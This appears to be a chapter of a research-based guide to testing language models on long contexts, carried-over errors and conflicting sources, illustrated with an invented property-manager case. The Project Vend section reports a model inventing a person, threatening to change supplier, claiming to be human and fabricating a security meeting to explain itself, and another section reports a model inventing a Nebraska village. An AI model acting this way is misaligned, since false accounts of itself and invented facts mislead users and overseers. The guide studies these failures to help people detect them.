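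Newer large models show much less of this effect. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage design with more recent models. For GPT-5.2 in English, the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. The effect shrank further when DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

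Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Liu and colleagues filled the input with the passages that a search system ranked most relevant to the question, while Li and colleagues picked theirs at random. Similar passages are easier to confuse with the right one. A test with twenty passages also can't show what happens at 200,000 tokens. In the Balzac test, which used far longer inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found stated facts almost equally well at every position. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still less accurate in the middle, falling to nearly 50% on questions that required an inference.

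Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues mathematically that the models' architecture favours the beginning and end of the input even before training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the effect to training on a mixture of tasks, some of which require recalling early material and others recent material. Both explanations could be true, since training could strengthen or weaken a bias already in the architecture. Someone testing a model only needs to place answerable facts at the beginning, middle and end of the input.

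### When the model finds the evidence and still fails

A longer input can make a model less accurate even if the model has no trouble finding the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. They also asked the models to recite the facts and the question, to check that the models could still find both. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

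The irrelevant text could have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced it with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked the two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, from attending to the filler, which left only the greater distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. It also fell when the blank spaces came before the facts, with the facts right next to the question.

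In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly wrote that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3. A test that counted only invented answers would have missed this mistaken abstention.

These are small, old models. The closed models that Du and colleagues tested, which are also old by now, generally lost less accuracy. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task with blank filler, and Gemini 2.0 got better at one set of maths problems. One extra step can reduce the loss. The model first copies out the relevant facts, and then a new prompt asks the question with only those facts. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had less to gain, and improved by at most about four points on a standard long-context benchmark.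 The method can't help when the model fails to find the relevant passage or copies the wrong facts.

### Results at a million tokens

Performance at a million tokens depends heavily on the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the stated facts in a million tokens of Balzac. But in *CorpusQA* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues asked the same model questions that required combining figures from many documents, such as which companies meet a certain financial condition. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% at 128,000 tokens to 37.3% at a million. The accuracy of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.2% to 50.7%.

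Searching for relevant passages first, a common way to shorten the input, lowered accuracy here. A system that did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 17.4% of questions correctly at a million tokens, because the answers depended on figures spread across the whole collection.

CorpusQA measures accuracy, so a low score doesn't show whether the models invented figures, missed documents or made arithmetic mistakes. Gemini 2.5 is also well behind the leading models of autumn 2026, for which there seem to be no comparable public results at a million tokens. Anyone who wants to use one of those models at that length has to test it themselves.

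### Choosing a safe length

Suppose the property manager can accept a fabrication rate of 2% but not 5%. She writes 300 trap questions about tenants who don't exist and clauses that particular leases don't contain. She also writes 100 questions with known answers drawn from the beginning, middle and end of the file. She starts with a 16,000-token file and adds leases to make longer ones. She checks that the new leases don't answer any of the trap questions or contradict the existing leases, because contradictions cause different errors.

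She asks the same questions at every length, each in a new conversation so that earlier mistakes can't affect later answers. Eliav's results show why using the same questions matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to improve between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens in one format, but the improvement disappeared on a fixed set of questions.

The manager accepts a length if the model gives specific answers to at most 8 of the 300 traps. A model with a true fabrication rate of 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 2% has an 85% chance. With 100 traps, a test about as strict would allow at most one specific answer, and a model with a true rate of 2% would fail it 60% of the time.

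She starts with the shortest file and stops at the first length that fails. Her results, which are invented for this example, look like this:

| Length in tokens | Specific answers to 300 traps | Fabrication rate | Right answers to 100 answerable questions | Passes the trap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3 | 1.0% | 98 | Yes |
| 32,000 | 5 | 1.7% | 96 | Yes |
| 64,000 | 7 | 2.3% | 83 | Yes |
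| 128,000 | 17 | 5.7% | 70 | No |

If she needs to rely on the rents the model reports, 32,000 tokens is a better limit than 64,000. Judging by the traps alone, 64,000 is safe, but at that length the model gets about one in six answerable questions wrong.

The 300 traps should be different questions. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives much less information, because a model that invents an answer to a question once will often do so again when asked the same question. She would also need more questions to show that fabrication had risen between two lengths. With a different set of questions at each length, she would need about 590 per length for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

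The limit applies only to the model, instructions and type of document she tested. If the 300 leases together exceed 32,000 tokens, she can split them into smaller files and ask about one file at a time. To get the total rent, she can have the model list the rent in each lease, then add up the amounts in a spreadsheet.

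## Checking for errors the model inherits from its own text

A model's mistake stays in its context, where later answers can repeat it, build on it or explain it away. Asking the model to check itself in the same conversation is unreliable because the wrong text is still there. Asking it about the doubtful claim in a new conversation is a better test. If a long exchange has gone wrong, restarting with a complete statement of the task usually works better than continuing.

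### Defending a first guess

In 2023, GPT-4 claimed that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this pattern snowballing. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through any of the steps the questions required. That word then became part of the context, and the explanation that followed had to fit it.

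The researchers extracted the false claims from these explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Since all the claims were false, a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well. Both models are long out of date. Still, the result suggests that a false explanation doesn't always come from a lack of knowledge.

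Telling the models to think step by step before answering helped a lot. They correctly answered every senator question, at least 90% of the prime number questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

### When a claim outlives its source

In a long session, a claim can stay in the context after the evidence for it is gone. Coding assistants such as Claude Code save space by summarising early turns or discarding tool output.

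Suppose the property manager's model misreads Hartwell's rent as $1,450 instead of $1,540 and puts the wrong figure in its notes. The software then removes the lease from the model's context to make room. When the manager asks about the rent a week later, the model answers $1,450, which agrees with everything left in its context. To find the error, the manager needs to check the lease rather than ask the model again.

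Huang, Choshen and colleagues estimated how often models carry errors over in real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They took 150 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs and had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies to the users' messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply had wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply.

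Most often, GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply after the user had asked for something different. In 27 cases it repeated a false fact. In one example from the paper, a user switched data-plotting methods, and the model introduced a bug by keeping a setting from the first method.

The researchers also tested whether the length of the history caused the errors. For 96 of the flagged replies, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carried-over errors in the new answers.

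Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the earlier replies matters more than their length. That seems right, but their test supports it less strongly than it appears to. Unrelated text contains no relevant claims for the model to carry over. The judge may also have flagged some of the original replies by mistake, and because only flagged replies were retested, those mistakes would look like fixed errors if the judge didn't repeat them.

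### Planting errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied inherited errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that there were few other ways to fail. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

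Small error rates add up quickly. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps has no errors with probability pⁿ. Half of all runs therefore survive

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A change that looks negligible on a test of single steps makes the model last ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the measure captured only new mistakes.

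With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Planted errors lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more, an effect called self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

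Self-conditioning can raise the error rate only after the first error in a run, because until then the history contains no errors. In an invented example, a model is 99% accurate at each step until its first mistake, at step 69 of 200, and 95% accurate from then on. It will make between six and seven more mistakes on average, compared with about one if its accuracy had stayed at 99%. Someone who finds an error early in a long transcript should therefore check everything after it.

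Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before each answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. Another reason they suggest is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work through each turn more independently. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

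The group also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. They estimate that something similar played a part in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test. The estimate is rough because it's often a matter of opinion whether a particular step was a mistake.

### Which part of the task fails

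A single accuracy score can hide which part of a long task is going wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separated the parts with a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the small model Qwen3-8B had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the record as a duplicate instead.

The count never went wrong in 8,000 steps, but the model's rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. It missed codes it had seen long before and flagged new codes as duplicates.

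Serval then introduced an error into the model's count, which had always been correct, by adding 10 to it in one of the model's own lines at about step 100. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When he repeated the runs with the correct count stated before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps each time.

The model still added one correctly at each step and had only inherited a wrong starting point, so this isn't quite self-conditioning. The error is hard to spot because every line follows from the one before. It also isn't surprising, since the task was to keep counting.

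A single correction may not be enough. In another test, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, which made the count fail in 15 of 20 runs. Stating the correct count before every message prevented all of these failures. When he stated it only once, after the first error, the results were mixed:

| After a single reminder | Runs |
|---|---|
| The count stayed right to the end | 4 |
| The count recovered, then failed again later | 4 |
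| The count was right only briefly | 1 |
| The count never recovered | 5 |
| Too few steps remained to tell | 1 |

All of these results come from one family of small models, with thinking mode off, on one artificial task in French. The reminders were also always correct. In real use, someone would need a reliable record outside the conversation to produce correct reminders.

### Getting lost in conversation

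Models also inherit errors from answers they gave before they had all the facts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. They split each instruction into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed no more than one piece per message. For comparison, they also gave the models each instruction in a single message, either in its original form or as all the pieces together.

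Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces, one message at a time, than when they received the original instruction. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the change in wording can't explain much of the drop.

The models became much less consistent in conversation. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Lowering the temperature to zero nearly removed this gap for GPT-4o when it got the full instruction, but a gap of about 30 points remained in conversation.

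Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full solution too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. When the missing details arrived, the models relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, although thinking mode helped in the adding task. In that task, each turn supplied everything the model needed for the next step. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the models had to guess or ask, and the reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

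The simulated users were unusual in that they gave out details one by one and always supplied everything in the end. But the problem appeared even when the researchers split an instruction into just two pieces. It didn't appear in a translation task, where the model could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

Later studies have mostly found the same problem, though its size varies. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment with ten models that answered questions using a search system. The average loss was 11.7%, and the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

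Some of the loss came from the search system, which found different documents when the question arrived in pieces. But even when it found every relevant passage in both versions, scores were 11.6 points lower in the conversational version. The study may also understate the problem, because the model had several chances to answer in each conversation and only its best answer counted.

Models can also do worse when users revise what they want partway through a conversation; *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30%. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code over eight turns as the requirements grew. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. A user who tests only the newest feature would miss these losses.

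The evidence from *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, is harder to interpret. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, but the second question may simply be harder.

### Text the model didn't write

A model can also inherit errors from a prefill, which is text that someone else has put in its turn. Developers use prefills, for example, to make a model start its reply in a particular format. The model then continues from the prefill as if it had written the text itself.

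Huang and colleagues used a large set of ChatGPT logs. GPT-5.2 hadn't written the earlier replies in those conversations, but it still carried over their errors. When the researchers replaced the replies with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, as if it had written them.

Models don't always accept prefilled text as their own. In one example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a Claude model a sentence about a crooked painting, prefilled the unrelated word "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident.

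Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier text. The model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether "bread" fitted the conversation.

According to the paper, this kind of self-knowledge is unreliable and depends heavily on the setup. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected an artificially added concept only about 20% of the time. So a model's claim about whether it meant to write something is weak evidence, and a log of who wrote each turn is much better.

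### The shopkeeper and April Fool's Day

*Project Vend*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes a strange case of confabulation in a long session, in which a model kept adding false claims to its own story. That spring, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers.

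On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home address of the Simpsons.

The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

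Claudius used April Fool's Day to explain why it had claimed to be human. Its notes recorded a meeting in which Anthropic security supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as a joke. The meeting never happened, and nobody had played such a joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

The invented meeting is a clear case of coherence repair. It reconciled two incompatible claims, that Claudius was a person and that it was a language model, by making the earlier false statements the result of someone else's prank. A reader who had only the notes would have found a tidy account of a fault and its cause.

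Anthropic doesn't claim to know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, though it notes that the setup was somewhat deceptive because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. The sequence looks like snowballing, with each false claim supporting the next. But this was one episode, and nobody reran it with the first false claim removed, so we can't tell whether the model's own text caused the later false claims.

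### Restarting, trimming and keeping the source

The best-supported remedy is to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. Laban and colleagues compared several ways of giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same information. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over four tasks.

| How the model got the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
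| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating every requirement at the end of the old conversation helped, but giving the model the same requirements in a new conversation worked much better. For GPT-4o, the difference was about 14 points. The earlier turns apparently hurt performance even when the model had every requirement.

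Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to gather everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. The user should first delete anything they didn't say, so that the model's assumptions don't carry over. The benefit of restating also depends on the system. Handa and Azad found that restating fully closed the gap for search systems that first pick out names or keywords from the question, but only partly closed it for others.

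If restarting isn't practical, trimming the history can help. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns of the adding task, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. They show the size of the gain only in a graph. Trimming works here because each new total depends only on the previous one, and it would fail if the model needed something from a turn that had been cut.

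Huang and colleagues tested ways of trimming the history of real conversations and used GPT-5 to compare the quality of the resulting replies. Replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange was often about as good as keeping everything. Both methods used roughly an eighth of the context. Keeping the user's messages but none of the model's replies lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. If the history has to be shortened, it's usually safer to cut the model's replies than the user's messages.

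Reminders can backfire. When Serval listed all the codes seen so far before each record, Qwen3-8B made fewer mistakes with duplicates, but its count went wrong in all 20 runs. In the adding task, asking models to recheck their work in the same conversation helped the Gemma models at first, but they ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

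The case for keeping sources next to summaries rests more on logic than on measurements. Once a summary has replaced its source, there is no source to check it against. The closest evidence is Serval's test with the planted count, where the model returned to the right number only when it had a correct record from outside its own text.

The property manager should therefore include the lease number and the sentence that states the rent in a note such as "Hartwell, $1,540 a month". Before relying on the figure, she can open a new conversation, paste in the lease without the note, and ask what the rent is without mentioning the earlier answer. If the two figures differ, she should read the clause herself. If they match, she has some reassurance but not proof, since ChatGPT failed to reject about a third of its own false claims even in a new session.

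## Checking how a model handles contradictory sources

When two sources contradict each other, a model often follows one without mentioning the other, and which one it follows can depend on their order. Sometimes it invents a fact that makes both sources seem true. To catch these problems, a user can ask the model to list any contradictions before asking for an answer, swap the order of the sources and compare the answers, and search for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

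### Two kinds of conflict

If Hartwell's lease lists the rent as $1,540 and a letter in the same file lists it as $1,600, the conflict is within the context. A conflict with parametric knowledge needs only one document. For example, a handbook in the file might say landlords can ask for a deposit of three months' rent, when the model learned in training that the legal limit is one month. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists a third kind, in which a model's knowledge is inconsistent and it gives different answers to the same question worded differently.

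When two documents conflict, a good answer normally reports both figures. When a document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the right response depends on the task. Suppose a handbook gives a limit of three months, but the model learned a different legal limit. A summary of the handbook should report three months, ideally with a warning, while an answer about the legal limit should question the handbook's figure. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which source the model should follow.

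### Memory heads and context heads

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked heads by how much they contributed to answers from memory, and separately by how much they contributed to answers from the context. It called the top 5% of the first ranking "memory heads" and the top 5% of the second "context heads". In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 heads, that makes 60 of each. In the paper's account, the conflict arises where the two groups deliver different answers to the last token of the prompt. A survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), places memory heads in the early and middle layers.

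Gaotang Li and colleagues found in *Memory vs. Context?* (2025) that heads can switch between these roles when the conflict changes slightly. Switching off the memory heads therefore may not reliably make a model follow its documents. Changing a single head may not push the model reliably towards either source, and the effects of several changes don't simply add up.

GPT-2 XL is also tiny by today's standards, and outside researchers can't inspect the heads of closed models. The two groups of heads help explain how a model can have two answers available at once, but they don't predict which one a current model will give.

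### Six ways for documents to disagree

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on conflicts within the context. Their dataset, ContextConflict, came out in September 2026. It has 5,781 samples, about 70% of which come unchanged from existing datasets. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates.

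Three of the six types of conflict have a right answer. In temporal conflicts, each statement was true at a different time. In misinformation conflicts, some of the evidence is false. In inferential conflicts, the contradiction appears only after some reasoning. The other three types call for a balanced summary, because the sources describe different people with the same name (ambiguity), give different levels of detail (granularity) or take opposing views (perspective). The table gives the results for four of the models. For summaries, it gives a score for how unevenly the model drew on its sources, from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (a single source).

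| Conflict | Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Right answers | 68.0% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 19.5% |
| Misinformation | Right answers | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Inferential | Right answers | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Ambiguity | Unevenness | 26.1 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| Granularity | Unevenness | 20.2 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 34.4 |
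| Perspective | Unevenness | 29.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 36.9 |

One temporal question is which university a researcher named Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One document places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. Another, dated 2038, is a celebration of his 14 years at Macquarie University. The documents are compatible, and the model only has to infer that he had been at Macquarie since 2024. Newer models have replaced all three closed models in the table and may do better on questions like this.

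The misinformation scores are harder to interpret because they depend partly on a model's prior knowledge. In one example, the question is whether activating a certain enzyme, for instance with the drug metformin, reduces established lung fibrosis in mice. One passage states that it does, and two false passages in the same scientific style suggest that it doesn't. The model must answer yes or no, and only "yes" counts as right. Nothing in the passages identifies the true one, so a reader without outside knowledge should answer that the evidence conflicts, but that would count as wrong.

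An answer to these questions can be well grounded and still wrong, because the evidence includes false passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 38.6% of the questions right, although an automatic check found support in the evidence for 89.9% of its claims.

### The advantage of coming first

To find out which sources a summary drew on, Yang and colleagues gave a small model different combinations of the evidence and measured how much each piece raised the probability of the summary's text. The results agreed only moderately with human ratings, about as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

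By this measure, the first piece of evidence accounted for 69.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries in ambiguity conflicts (an even split would have given it roughly 34%), 38.4% in granularity conflicts (roughly 19%) and 35.0% in perspective conflicts (roughly 22%). All seven models favoured earlier evidence, and larger models weren't always more balanced.

One ambiguity sample describes two men named Peter Cusack, a British sound artist and an Australian rugby league player. If the artist comes first, a summary might cover his recordings at length and barely mention rugby. Checking the summary line by line wouldn't reveal the omission.

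Yang and colleagues also shuffled the evidence, and "Evidence 1" still contributed most in both models they tested this way. They conclude that reordering doesn't remove the bias. The paper doesn't make clear whether "Evidence 1" then refers to the new first piece or the original one. Their conclusion makes sense if it refers to the new first piece, since some piece always has to come first. If the label stayed with the original piece, the result would suggest that something in its content, rather than its position, explains the effect.

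The models' activations may reflect more conflicts than their answers do. A classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's activations could distinguish conflicting inputs from consistent ones for most types of conflict. However, the researchers made the consistent inputs by removing evidence, so the classifier may have relied partly on input length.

### An invented village in Nebraska

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) studied conflicts with a model's memory. Six models were asked 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Two of the models were tested with reasoning both on and off. Each question came with a distractor, a wrong answer of the right type.

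In one condition, a prefilled answer made it look as if the model had already responded. For the question of who directed the film *Supercock*, that answer was Gus Trikonis. The user then claimed to have found a source naming David Nutter and asked the model to think step by step, rate its confidence and answer again. In a second condition, the model had to answer only from the document. In a third, it had to use its own knowledge and was warned that the document might contain errors.

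When told to use only the document, models gave the distractor 97.8% of the time, as they should have. They gave it 2,263 times across all three conditions. The paper also gives this total as 2,763, but its counts for each model add up to 2,263. About two thirds of these distractor answers must have come from the document-only condition. By subtraction, models in the other two conditions followed the distractor in just under a third of the answers that clearly chose a side.

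Software then searched the answers that adopted the distractor's false claim for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training", which present the claim as the model's own knowledge. It flagged 15.2% of these answers for Llama 4 Maverick and between 3.6% and 6.2% for the other models. When someone checked the flags by hand, about 40% were wrong, which lowers Llama's rate to about 9%.

The best example concerns The Hague, for which the distractor was Douglas County. Llama wrote that it had found there is "indeed a The Hague, a village in Nebraska", in Douglas County. Nebraska has a Douglas County, but no such village. The model resolved the contradiction by inventing a place for which the document would be right, though it could have rejected the document or said that it didn't fit the Dutch city.

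When a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar but more honest answer. It described the astronomer, then added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. It had no evidence for a second man either, but its wording showed readers that this was a guess.

The 9% figure is uncertain. The search misses any invention that comes without a phrase like "I know". The rate also includes answers from the document-only condition, where the model had little reason to claim knowledge of its own. If all of Llama's inventions came from the other two conditions, its rate there would be roughly twice as high.

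Jeripity Venkata found that models are more likely to accept a false document about an obscure subject than about a famous one. Readers are also less likely to spot an error when the subject is obscure.

### A mild effect that depends on the judge

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found much less trouble. In the study, nine open-weight models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in four languages. Some lists were true, some had real names and dates swapped in from elsewhere, and some had fictional names and dates.

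The model Kimi K3 scored how accurately each text reflected its list, on a scale from 1 to 5. Texts based on true lists averaged 4.49 and texts based on false lists averaged 4.44, a difference of 0.049. Telling the models to treat the lists as authoritative made almost no difference.

A few outputs did reflect a conflict between the data and the model's memory. When the data put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, Llama 4 Scout changed the year to 1620, which is historically correct but didn't match the data. When the data dated an album by the singer Karel Kryl to 1848, its output included the objection that he hadn't been born yet. Both responses broke the instructions, but a reader could see the problem only in the second.

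The task probably explains much of the contrast with the Nebraska village. Kochelka and colleagues asked for the data in sentences, which resembles the document-only condition in the May study, and in both the models mostly kept to what they had been given. The models also often failed to recognise false data. The best one sorted only 54.2% of the lists correctly into true, false and fictional, where guessing would get a third right. This failure can't fully explain the contrast, though, because the large models scored almost the same on lists they believed were false (4.92) as on lists they believed were true (4.94).

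When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts, the penalty for false data was 0.177, three to four times larger than with Kimi. DeepSeek agreed with human scores less often than Kimi did, but Kimi scored texts based on true data 0.35 points higher than people did, and texts based on false data only 0.16 points higher. This difference in bias is larger than the whole effect Kimi found, so there may be no real effect.

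This is a reason to distrust any small difference between true and false inputs measured by only one automatic judge. A judge that agrees with people overall may still favour one kind of input, so researchers need to compare its scores with human scores separately for each kind. The right-answer scores in ContextConflict are less exposed to this problem because they come from comparing answers with a key. Llama's corrected rate of 9% is more exposed because the correction uses the same error estimate for every model, and some models may write "I know" more often than others.

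### Making a conflict visible

Before asking for the rent, the property manager can ask the model to "list every passage that gives Hartwell's rent, with its date and document, and say whether they agree." This order is meant to prevent snowballing, because there is no earlier answer for the model's text to stay consistent with. None of the studies above measured how much this helps. The wording should be neutral, because a request to find the contradiction implies there is one. She can also try the same request on a file whose documents agree, to see whether the model reports conflicts that don't exist.

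Next, she can swap the order of the documents. Because answers vary from run to run, she should ask several times in each order, always in a new conversation. The results in this table are invented:

| Documents supplied | Only $1,540 | Only $1,600 | Both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter alone | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lease, then letter | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Letter, then lease | 2 | 6 | 2 |

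The model reads each document correctly on its own, but when given both, it usually answers with the figure that comes first. It mentions the disagreement in only 4 of 20 answers. If it had answered $1,540 in both orders, the order wouldn't explain its choice. The model might have a good reason to trust a lease over a letter, but it should still mention the letter. With more than two documents, rotating them lets each come first once.

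For a matter of public knowledge, such as the legal limit on deposits, she should also ask the question without any documents. If the model gives the same answer with and without the handbook, and that answer contradicts the handbook, the model is probably answering from memory.

If the model explains the difference, for instance by writing that Hartwell's rent "rose to $1,600 after a review in June", the manager should check whether the review took place, because the model may have invented it, as it did the postponed delivery.

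### Searching for both sides

When a model works with a large archive, it may see only the passages that a search finds, and a search for a claim tends to find text that supports it. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark that includes contradictions. It has 100 artificial conversations of up to 10 million tokens, with questions about what the user said. They tested four models, now old, with three ways of handling the history. No combination of model and method scored above 5.3% on contradictions at any length. The same models did far better at saying that information was missing, scoring up to 82.8%.

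In *Context as an Environment*, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) report much better results with a system called Scroll, which keeps every message word for word in a numbered log outside the model's context. The model writes short programs to search the log, and only what those programs print enters its context.

One question in BEAM is whether someone called Pamela ever helped to coordinate vendors or saved setup time at the user's events. The model first searched for Pamela and vendors, and found several passages suggesting she had. It then searched for her name with words such as "didn't" and "never", and found a message in which the user said Pamela hadn't briefed any entertainers or saved coordination time, and that the claim had been a misunderstanding.

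A later passage again credited Pamela with saving time, but the assistant had written it, so the model checked the user's own messages. The user had confirmed only that Pamela had phoned three vendors for ratings, which saved some follow-up work. After one more search for later corrections, the model explained the conflict, gave both sides and said which parts were right. It met all four of the benchmark's criteria. According to Lin and colleagues, the model searched for contrary evidence before answering in successful runs, which it never did in failed ones.

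On BEAM's longest conversations, Scroll scored far higher on contradictions than the three other systems with published results for them:

| System | Contradictions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| Exabase M-1 | 58.8 | 68.0 |
| Hindsight | 56.9 | 64.1 |
| Mem0 | 32.5 | 48.6 |

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the systems used different underlying models and the other scores come from their developers' own tests. Most of Scroll's developers work for Alibaba, which also makes the model that ran it and the one that judged its answers. The contradiction score appears to rest on only about 20 questions.

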